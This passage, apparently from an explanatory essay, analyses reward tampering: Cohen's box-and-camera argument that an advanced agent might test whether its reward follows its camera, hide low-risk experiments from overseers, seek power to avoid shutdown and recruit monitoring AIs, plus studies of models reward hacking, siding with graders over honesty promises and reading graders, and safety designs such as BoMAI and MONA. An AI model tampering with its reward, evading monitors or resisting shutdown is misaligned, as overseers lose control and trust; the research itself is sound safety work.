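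No experiment can produce the opposite result, in which the reward follows the box while the camera records something else, because the reward always arrives through the camera. More generally, Cohen and colleagues state that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate "the message from the referent", and that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself the goal.

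An article in The Conversation extends the argument beyond the box to any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback. If a person types in how satisfied they are, for example, then under the distal model the reward depends on their satisfaction, and under the proximal model it depends on the number they type.

### What the test is worth

Suppose the agent acts once a second. While it works on improving the world, the box shows 0.6, and if it stops working, the number drops to 0. If the agent knew that the proximal model was true, it could hold a 1 in front of the camera and earn 1 per second. The answer changes what the agent does only in that case, so if the proximal model has probability q, perfect information is worth 0.4q per second. (If q is above 0.6, the agent would cover the camera without testing first.)

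The agent loses 0.6 in reward for each second it spends on the test instead of its work. Dividing the total loss by the test's value gives a break-even horizon of 1.5/q seconds for a one-second test and 90/q seconds for a one-minute test.

| Probability of the proximal model | Break-even horizon, one-second test | Break-even horizon, one-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
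| 1 in 100 | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in a million | 17 days | 2.9 years |
| 1 in a billion | 48 years | 2,900 years |

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says an agent clearly shouldn't bother to test between two models if it thinks one is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. It should test if the models are comparably plausible, testing would sacrifice little, and it will be acting for a good while longer.

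This contrast changes both the odds and the horizon, but the formula separates their effects. With five rewards to come and odds of a billion to one, the one-second test gains an expected 2 billionths of a unit and loses 0.6. At even odds, the expected gain from the same five rewards is 1 unit, so the agent should test despite its short horizon. An agent that planned a century ahead would run the one-second test even at odds of a billion to one, but not the one-minute test.

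### The six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so takes account of the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost it relatively little.
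5. Its actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would let it take over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first assumption, the agent's hypotheses include the proximal model. In Cohen's example, an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to guess what might earn reward and test its guesses. A fixed habit would not be enough, because the agent has to learn what its task is while it acts.

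Under the second assumption, the agent does something like the calculation above. Cohen doesn't think every advanced agent has to do this, and has designed one that doesn't, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way. Under the third assumption, q is not tiny. The fourth is that the agent gives up little by running the test, compared with everything it hopes to gain later. This fails for a myopic agent, because any test takes up a large share of the time it cares about.

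These four assumptions are meant to lead to the test, and the last two to what follows it. An agent that has confirmed the proximal model will try to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible. If it taped a number to the lens, people would notice and switch it off, so Cohen expects it to seek enough power to prevent that. It could always do more to protect the camera, and for an agent with a planning horizon of a million years, lowering the risk of losing everything from one in a million to one in ten million is worth about 0.9 years of full reward. The article in The Conversation concludes that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

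People would resist, and the sixth assumption addresses this. They might also use other AI systems to watch the agent. Cohen replies that the argument applies to those systems too. If the most capable agent offered to secure their rewards along with its own, they would have no reason to refuse.

The fifth assumption also affects whether the test is worth running, though Cohen's division of the argument makes this hard to see. If the agent could never act on the answer without being switched off, it would behave the same way whichever model was true, and the test would be worth nothing. If the agent assigns probability s to gaining enough control to use the answer, the value of the test falls to 0.4qs per second. If s is 1%, the agent needs a horizon 100 times as long as those in the table.

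### Why a chess program would not bother

Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for a program that only plays chess. Its distal model is that winning brings reward. Its proximal model is that a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating a game of chess, and that reward arrives when the computer evaluates the game as won. The proximal model includes much that the program has no other use for. Under AIXI's prior, 100 extra bits in the proximal model would make the break-even horizon about 10³⁰ times as long.

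The test would also be hard to carry out. A chess program can only choose moves, so to find out whether its reward comes from winning or from the computer registering a win, it might have to use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching. With a prior this low and a test this difficult, almost any planning horizon is too short to make the test worthwhile.

An agent that works with cameras, computers and people, by contrast, has to model them anyway, so it needs few extra bits to represent the hypothesis that its reward follows the camera. It also has many ways to intervene between the camera and the box. An agent that can do a wider range of work will therefore find the proximal model more plausible and the test easier to run.

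### Why the designers would not expect it

The agent has two world-models, but suppose its designers have only one, in which reward is the number on the box. In that model, a sheet of paper can't change the reward, so the test wastes time and no result could improve the agent's choices. The designers would therefore put the test's value at zero, however far ahead the agent plans.

The agent's record would not correct them, because as long as q is below 0.6, the agent works on improving the world just as it would if it were certain of the distal model. Its behavior first differs when it reaches for the paper.

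Good's theorem concerns only the agent's own expected payoff, so it does not protect the designers either. In the example, the answer raises the agent's reward from 0.6 to 1 per second, while the number on the box, which is what the designers care about, drops from 0.6 to 0.

### A prior that favours the intended model

Designers could try to make the agent nearly certain of the distal model from the start. How certain it must be depends on its horizon. If it plans a million years ahead, the one-minute test is worth running unless the probability of the proximal model is below about 3 in a trillion. Under a prior based on program length, those odds correspond to a difference of only 38 bits. Each doubling of the horizon adds one more bit, so a fairly small difference in program length can rule out the test even for a very patient agent.

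Controlling the prior at all is harder. An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that this is not the real reward. The designers would need a way to tell it, such as a button that cancels the reward. The distal model would fit without any change, but so would a slightly longer proximal model in which the reward is the number the camera sees except when someone presses the button. Cohen thinks designers might be able to add enough such complications for the agent to ignore the proximal model altogether, and would like researchers to find out whether this is reasonable.

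In practice, the proximal model could be the shorter one. Without a magic box, the distal model has to describe what the designers want, which may take far more bits than describing a number in a wire. A preference for short programs would then favour the proximal model.

### When the test risks shutdown

People who see an agent covering its camera might switch it off for good. This is a permanent cost, like the farmer's fungus, so a longer horizon does not outweigh it. Suppose the test leads to shutdown with probability d. If the time it takes is negligible, the test is worthwhile only if

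0.4q(1 − d) > 0.6d

d must be below 25% when the two models are equally likely, and below about 0.7% when the proximal model has a probability of 1 in 100. Even a small chance of being switched off would therefore deter an agent that thinks the proximal model is unlikely.

Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find a low-risk experiment. For example, it could briefly block a camera without alarming anyone. Acting on the result is more dangerous for the agent, but it can delay doing so until it is confident that nobody can stop it.

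This reply works only for agents much more capable than their overseers. Cohen doubts that the argument would hold for a only somewhat advanced agent, because if it can't take over the world, people will shut it off when it does anything that looks bad. Oversight therefore gives moderately capable agents a good reason not to tamper, but that reason weakens as they get better at avoiding detection or resisting shutdown.

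### Reward defined over states of the world

Another objection is that designers could reward the state of the world instead of a perception of it. The agent would then gain nothing by fooling the camera. In Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it through experiments, which may require giving up some reward. For example, a robot has to sort balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it runs a test. This robot also experiments to learn about its reward, but it has no reason to tamper with its scales, because its designers have already defined the reward in terms of weight.

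Kosoy shows that some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn. If two states differ in reward but in nothing the agent could observe, no experiment can tell it which one it is in. Kosoy therefore defines a state by what the agent would observe after each possible sequence of actions, and proves that for any suitable reward over such states, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. A further theorem bounds how much the agent loses while it learns, provided none of its mistakes are permanent.

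Under this definition, a sheet of paper in front of the camera doesn't count as an improvement in the world, because the agent could remove it and see the box. But suppose the agent sealed the camera in so thoroughly that no later action could reveal the true number. Its future observations would be the same as in a world where the box really showed 1, so the two would count as the same state and earn the same reward. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's past observations, which could still differ between the two cases if the agent remembered sealing the camera.

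Earlier work found similar limits. According to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that maximised an inner reward, calculated from the state of the world, would probably not wirehead. But it is generally hard to tell from an opaque description of the state whether something has modified the agent's senses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses basing reward on the agent's beliefs, and points out that beliefs can't contain more information than the history of observations they summarise.

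Cohen's main reply is that nobody knows how to write the required definition for a goal as broad as making the world better. Designers have no clear way to turn those words into a program that chooses actions accordingly. They therefore have to use some physical process to tell the agent how well it is doing, and the agent can intervene in that process. Cohen says no proposal so far has been convincing, but does not claim that a solution is impossible. Kosoy's approach is most promising for goals that designers can define exactly, such as sorting balls by weight.

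### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The agent described so far plans for reward because it was designed to. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training generally doesn't produce such an agent. The essay concerns methods that adjust a neural network directly so that it repeats whatever earned reward.

Turner's example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a human presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which concerned rubbish and bins. Later the AI learns that the button causes this strengthening. Its training hasn't taught it to choose actions for the sake of the button, so it has no reason to seize the button. If it cares about tidying up, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away.

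If Turner is right, the first two assumptions can fail even for a very capable system. An AI that only aims to clear rubbish would make the same choices whether its past reward came from the clean floor or the button. Finding out which it was would not help it clear more rubbish, so the test would have no value at any horizon.

Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward maximisers. Selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with it, such as a clean floor. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't make that their goal.

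One of Cohen's replies in the interview is that evolution is slow and tests changes only on real lives. A training program can also use simulated situations, so it can correct a rule of thumb before it fails in reality. For example, evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training program that could simulate them would not need that time. Cohen also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to earn reward.

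A more basic reply is that Cohen uses "reward" for whatever observations an agent treats as evidence about its goal. An agent that faces a series of new games needs such observations to learn what each game requires, and it may be able to interfere with them. In Cohen's terms, a system that cares only about winning at chess is overwhelmingly convinced that reward comes from winning. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, but Cohen's more easily leads people to ask whether the system might have a second hypothesis.

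This answers Turner for systems that must work out new goals as they go along. It is a weaker answer for a system whose training has already fixed its aims, because such a system has little left to learn about them.

Turner and Cohen disagree less about ideal planners than about trained models. Turner says that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant, but considers this irrelevant to real systems. Even for AIXI, "always" is too strong, since a dogmatic prior could keep it from ever trying. The box-and-camera argument therefore holds fairly well for an agent that plans for long-run reward, gives the proximal model a reasonable prior and can use the test's result. Experiments are needed to determine how far it applies to trained models.

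### What trained models do

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner now considers models that aim directly at reward more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged the company's model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

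Models cheat on tasks much more often than that, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers to its tests. Turner counts this as finding an unintended solution, not as seeking the reward signal for its own sake. The two are often hard to tell apart because a model may do the same thing for either reason.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate some of these reasons. A model's grader is the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues what they intend behaves just like one that pursues the grader's approval, as with the box and the camera. The researchers therefore trained one copy of a model on invented documents to make it believe that the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.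 They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows which authority the model follows.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the authority each model followed.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

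| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

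These results weaken the claim that trained models are indifferent to how people or programs score them. They also bear on the value of information, because the late version of o3 often chose its actions based on what it believed about its grader. A model like this could score higher if it first found out what the grader rewards, and it would have more reason to find out if it expected to face the same grader many times.

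That still falls short of the box-and-camera test. The researchers supplied the beliefs themselves, so the main results don't show whether a model would give something up to acquire them. The method also can't distinguish valuing approval for its own sake from valuing it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority. Even a model that follows its grader might not tamper with the signal that carries the grader's score.

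Models sometimes look for this information. On the tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 searched for or read the grader itself in up to a third of samples. Reading a file takes a model very little effort, but some agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 put their own tasks at risk to help others learn how the scoring worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

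## Agent designs under which such a test does not pay

In the box-and-camera example, the agent gains from testing where its reward comes from if

0.4 × q × s × H > 0.6 × T

where q is the probability of the proximal model, s is the probability that the agent could get enough control to use the answer, H is the number of seconds it plans for, and T is the length of the test in seconds. Researchers have proposed several agents for which this inequality, or the reasoning behind it, fails. Each design also stops the agent from running some experiments that its designers would want.

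### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a Bayesian agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It works in episodes of fixed length. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. At the start of an episode, the agent finds the world-model with the highest posterior probability and follows the plan that would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true. It gives no weight to rewards in later episodes.

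Such an agent has little reason to experiment. It won't give up reward now to do better in the next episode, and because it plans with one world-model at a time, it sees no benefit in comparing that model with a rival. As with Mentee, a human mentor does the exploring instead. The mentor is separate from the operator and takes over each episode with probability

min(1, η × expected information gain)

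where η is a constant that the designers choose. The information gain covers both the world-models and the mentor's policy, including changes in belief that would never affect a decision.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the probability of calling the mentor tends to zero. As with Inq, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, and the expected amount it learns in each episode is at least proportional to the square of that episode's probability. For example, with η = 1, two equally likely world-models and a mentor whose policy the agent already knows, the expected sum is at most 1.39, so the probability of calling the mentor can exceed 10% in no more than 139 episodes on average. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would. Both results assume that the prior gives some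 probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy.

Myopia alone does not rule out the camera test. Suppose an episode lasts an hour, so H is 3,600, and s = 1. A one-minute test is then worthwhile if q is above 1 in 40, and a one-second test if q is above 1 in 2,400. The design therefore also lowers s by sealing the agent's computer in a room with the operator. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The agent can persuade the operator to do something outside, but by the time the operator does it, the rewards the agent maximizes are already fixed.

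The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each pair of walls. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the setup, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the sealed room and notes that an automated reward-giver could replace the operator for simple tasks.

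The room does not rule out every version of the proximal model. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer, rather than the number the operator types. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past equally well.

Cohen and colleagues multiply a world-model's prior by bᶜ, where c is the number of memory cells it uses to simulate events during an episode and b is a number between 0 and 1. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory without penalty. A model in which the outside world affects the current episode's reward has to track that world during the episode, which should take extra cells. With b = 0.001, ten extra cells divide the prior by 10³⁰. As b approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the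 agent will eventually plan only with models in which outside events it causes cannot affect the current episode's reward.

The weakest assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for it, which Cohen and colleagues call preliminary, comes from ten simple control tasks, in which successful neural networks were generally larger when the task had more variables. But for two walking tasks with 24 variables each, the networks had layers of 400 and 1,600 units, so the number of variables is only a rough guide to network size. The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it settles on a safe model. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans there.

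BoMAI could propose a cancer treatment but would have no reason to arrange a trial whose results came back after the episode ended. It also earns reward for a convincing answer, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the operators could use a later episode to ask it for the best argument against an earlier proposal.

### Myopic training with an overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon further, usually to a single step, but let a person or another model supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA trains it to maximise

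present reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Under this objective, an agent that covers the camera gives up 0.6 now, and the higher rewards that would follow don't count. An overseer who believes that reward follows the box sees no use in the test and gives it no approval. The agent's training therefore depends on the belief that the test is worthless, which the designers also held in the original example but which had no effect on the agent there.

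The agent can still run useful experiments if the overseer understands them. The farmer's first soil test brought no benefit by itself, but an overseer who knew the two-test plan could approve it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward the best policy would go on to earn, the myopic agent is optimal. If approval equals the reward some expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert. But the agent loses any plan whose value the overseer can't see. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder.

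"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, however trivial, and for code that passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training but did better on tests it had not written.

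In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about that. The ordinary agent averaged more, although a monitor penalised any mention of nationality and almost never found one. The ordinary agent had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

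The third task resembles the box and camera. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver two. A detour of 20 steps reduces its reward by only 0.2, so the agent gains by tampering as soon as its horizon is long enough to include the second box. The one-step agent with accurate approval delivered one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did so without tampering. The horizon could also be longer without leading to tampering when blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one.

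The MONA results show that a shorter horizon can remove the incentive to tamper even when nobody has noticed the tampering. They don't show whether MONA would stop an agent that was unsure where its reward came from and could run a test to find out, because none of these agents had to decide whether to run a deliberate test. The language models found ways to cheat by trial and error, and the grid agents used a planning algorithm that already had the rules of the grid.

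The method depends most on keeping approval separate from outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this improved the copy's decisions. An overseer who consults a prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

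MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing the expected test answers into code. And a myopic agent might begin a longer scheme by accident if the first step is itself rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They intended it for agents whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

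### Planning for the worst case

An agent can plan far ahead and still refuse to test if it judges each plan by its worst plausible result. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a Bayesian agent that ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest value in the least favourable of these models:

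maximise over policies: the minimum, over the models kept, of expected discounted reward

Suppose the agent with the camera gives the distal and proximal models a probability of one half each, and β is 0.95. It then keeps both models. If it continues working, it earns 0.6 per second under either model. If it tests first, it later earns 1 per second under the proximal model, but under the distal model it still earns only 0.6 and loses the time spent testing. The worst case of testing is therefore slightly worse than the worst case of working, whatever the horizon. The same holds as long as the distal model has a probability of at least 1 − β.

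Pessimism rules out valuable tests as well as dangerous ones. A pessimistic farmer would never buy the laboratory test, because in the worst case the old variety is the right one and the farmer loses 5 by testing, however many harvests follow.

Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor too. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It lets the real mentor act if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. In the farmer's case, the agent would sometimes draw the world where the new variety is better and a mentor who sows it, and would then let the real mentor decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring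 approaches zero.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program in a suitable complexity class could recognise from the agent's history. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through the mentor's actions, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a rival model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and c is this rival's prior probability divided by w. Nothing the agent sees can count against the rival before E happens. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the rival, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. This is like the threat in a dogmatic prior, except that here the threat can be very improbable and still deter the agent.

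The guarantee applies even if the designers never thought of E. But the threshold β may have to be extremely close to 1. If the rival's program is 20 bits longer than the true one, c is about one in a million under a prior based on program length. If w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee then needs a β within about a hundred-billionth of 1. An agent that cautious would consider a huge number of unlikely dangers and might defer to the mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter point out that learning from the mentor first would raise w.

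The guarantee also applies only to first occurrences. If the mentor once covers the camera to clean it, the guarantee no longer applies to covering the camera. And it assumes that the agent can represent the true world and calculate with all the models it keeps, which is impossible in practice except in very simple settings.

### Staying close to an imitator

A more practical constraint is to penalise an agent for acting differently from a model trained to imitate people. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In bits, this is the average, over what the agent would do, of

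log₂ (agent's probability of the actions / imitator's probability of the actions)

If a person would never cover the camera, a perfect imitator would give that action a probability of zero, and the penalty for covering it would be infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a Bayesian imitator doesn't give the same protection, because it is unsure what the person would do. It gives some probability to strange possibilities that it can't rule out, and a reward-maximising agent can exploit them.

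The penalty for exploiting such an imitator is easy to bound. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, to the hypothesis that from now on the person would keep the camera covered. It must then assign a long sequence of camera-covering at least 2⁻³⁰ times the probability that this hypothesis assigns it. The total penalty is therefore at most 30 bits, however long the sequence lasts, because after the first few actions the imitator assigns high probability to the rest. If each bit subtracts 1 unit of reward and covering the camera adds 0.4 per second, the gain offsets the penalty after at most 75 seconds. Like the fixed loss of reward from a test, the penalty is outweighed when the planning horizon is long enough.

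The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person assigns, so covering the camera is forbidden if even one of those models gives it zero probability. With sufficiently cautious settings, the constraint is at least as strong as one based on the person's true policy. The paper describes this rule as avoiding "anything I might never do", in contrast to avoiding what the agent knows the person would never do. However, in an unfamiliar situation there may be no course of action close enough to the imitator. The agent then has to ask for help, and it may need human oversight indefinitely.

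A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor by more often choosing the better of the actions the mentor already takes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues analyse planners that, unlike the designs so far, are not uncertain about their reward. S is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ is the settings of the agent's reward function at that time. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S, Θₜ), so it may gain by changing the settings. The alternative agent, planning at time k, maximises the sum of R(S, Θₖ), so it judges every future state by the reward function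 it has at time k.

This agent would gain nothing by increasing the rewards that a later version of the function assigns. Testing whether it could do so has no value at any horizon, because the result would not change how it ranks any two futures.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which the user wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change which objects earn reward by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.

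An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function behaves differently depending on whether it takes into account that a later change to the function would alter its actions. If it does, it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would always follow its present function, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the squares, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds as intended. The second agent is easier to correct, but it doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

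Neither version prevents the agent from tampering with the information the function receives. If the reward function's input is the camera's picture, the agent knows from the start that a sheet of paper showing 1 scores higher than a box showing 0.6, so it can cover the camera without running any test. Removing uncertainty about the reward therefore helps only if the function already refers to the right thing, which is the main difficulty in the box and camera example.

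The result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own choices. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Because the correctable agent never plans for a change in its goal, it has no reason to ask the user what they want, or to avoid actions it would regret after its goal was corrected.

### Learning a goal without influencing it

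An agent that has to learn what people want must be uncertain about its goal, and it may be able to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor goal. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking either provides no information. The child will still ask the mother, because her answer sets the goal that is easier to satisfy.

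Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change which goal it expects to end up with. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't be rigged, because the posterior after an experiment, averaged over the possible results, always equals the prior.

An agent with a riggable process may even choose an action that is worse by every standard it could adopt. Suppose that visiting the mother lowers the value of the outcome by 2. By the banker's standard, visiting her is then worth 8 and visiting the father 10. By the doctor's standard, the values are −1 and 1. Visiting the father is better by both standards, but the child visits the mother because it compares 8, the value of visiting her and becoming a banker, with 1, the value of visiting the father and becoming a doctor.

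An agent may still manipulate its goal even when the average goal is fixed. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it will want the other side to win. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the process isn't riggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

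Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for an uninfluenceable process, in which the goal depends only on facts about the world and the agent's observations reveal those facts. If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour, asking either one reveals their preference without influencing the child's goal. When the facts don't determine the goal, designers can have the agent use the goal it would have learned by following some fixed, safe policy. The child could adopt the answer it would have heard from a parent chosen in advance.

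An uninfluenceable learner again values information about its goal. This can lead to welcome experiments, such as asking the user, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might also interrogate the user by force. The design's weakest point is the assumed link between what people say or do and what they want. The agent never observes the true goal, so it can't learn this link from experience, and the designers have to specify it. If they get it wrong, the agent may trust data it has corrupted or dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The method based on a safe policy avoids specifying this link, but the agent must predict what would have happened if it had followed that policy. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.
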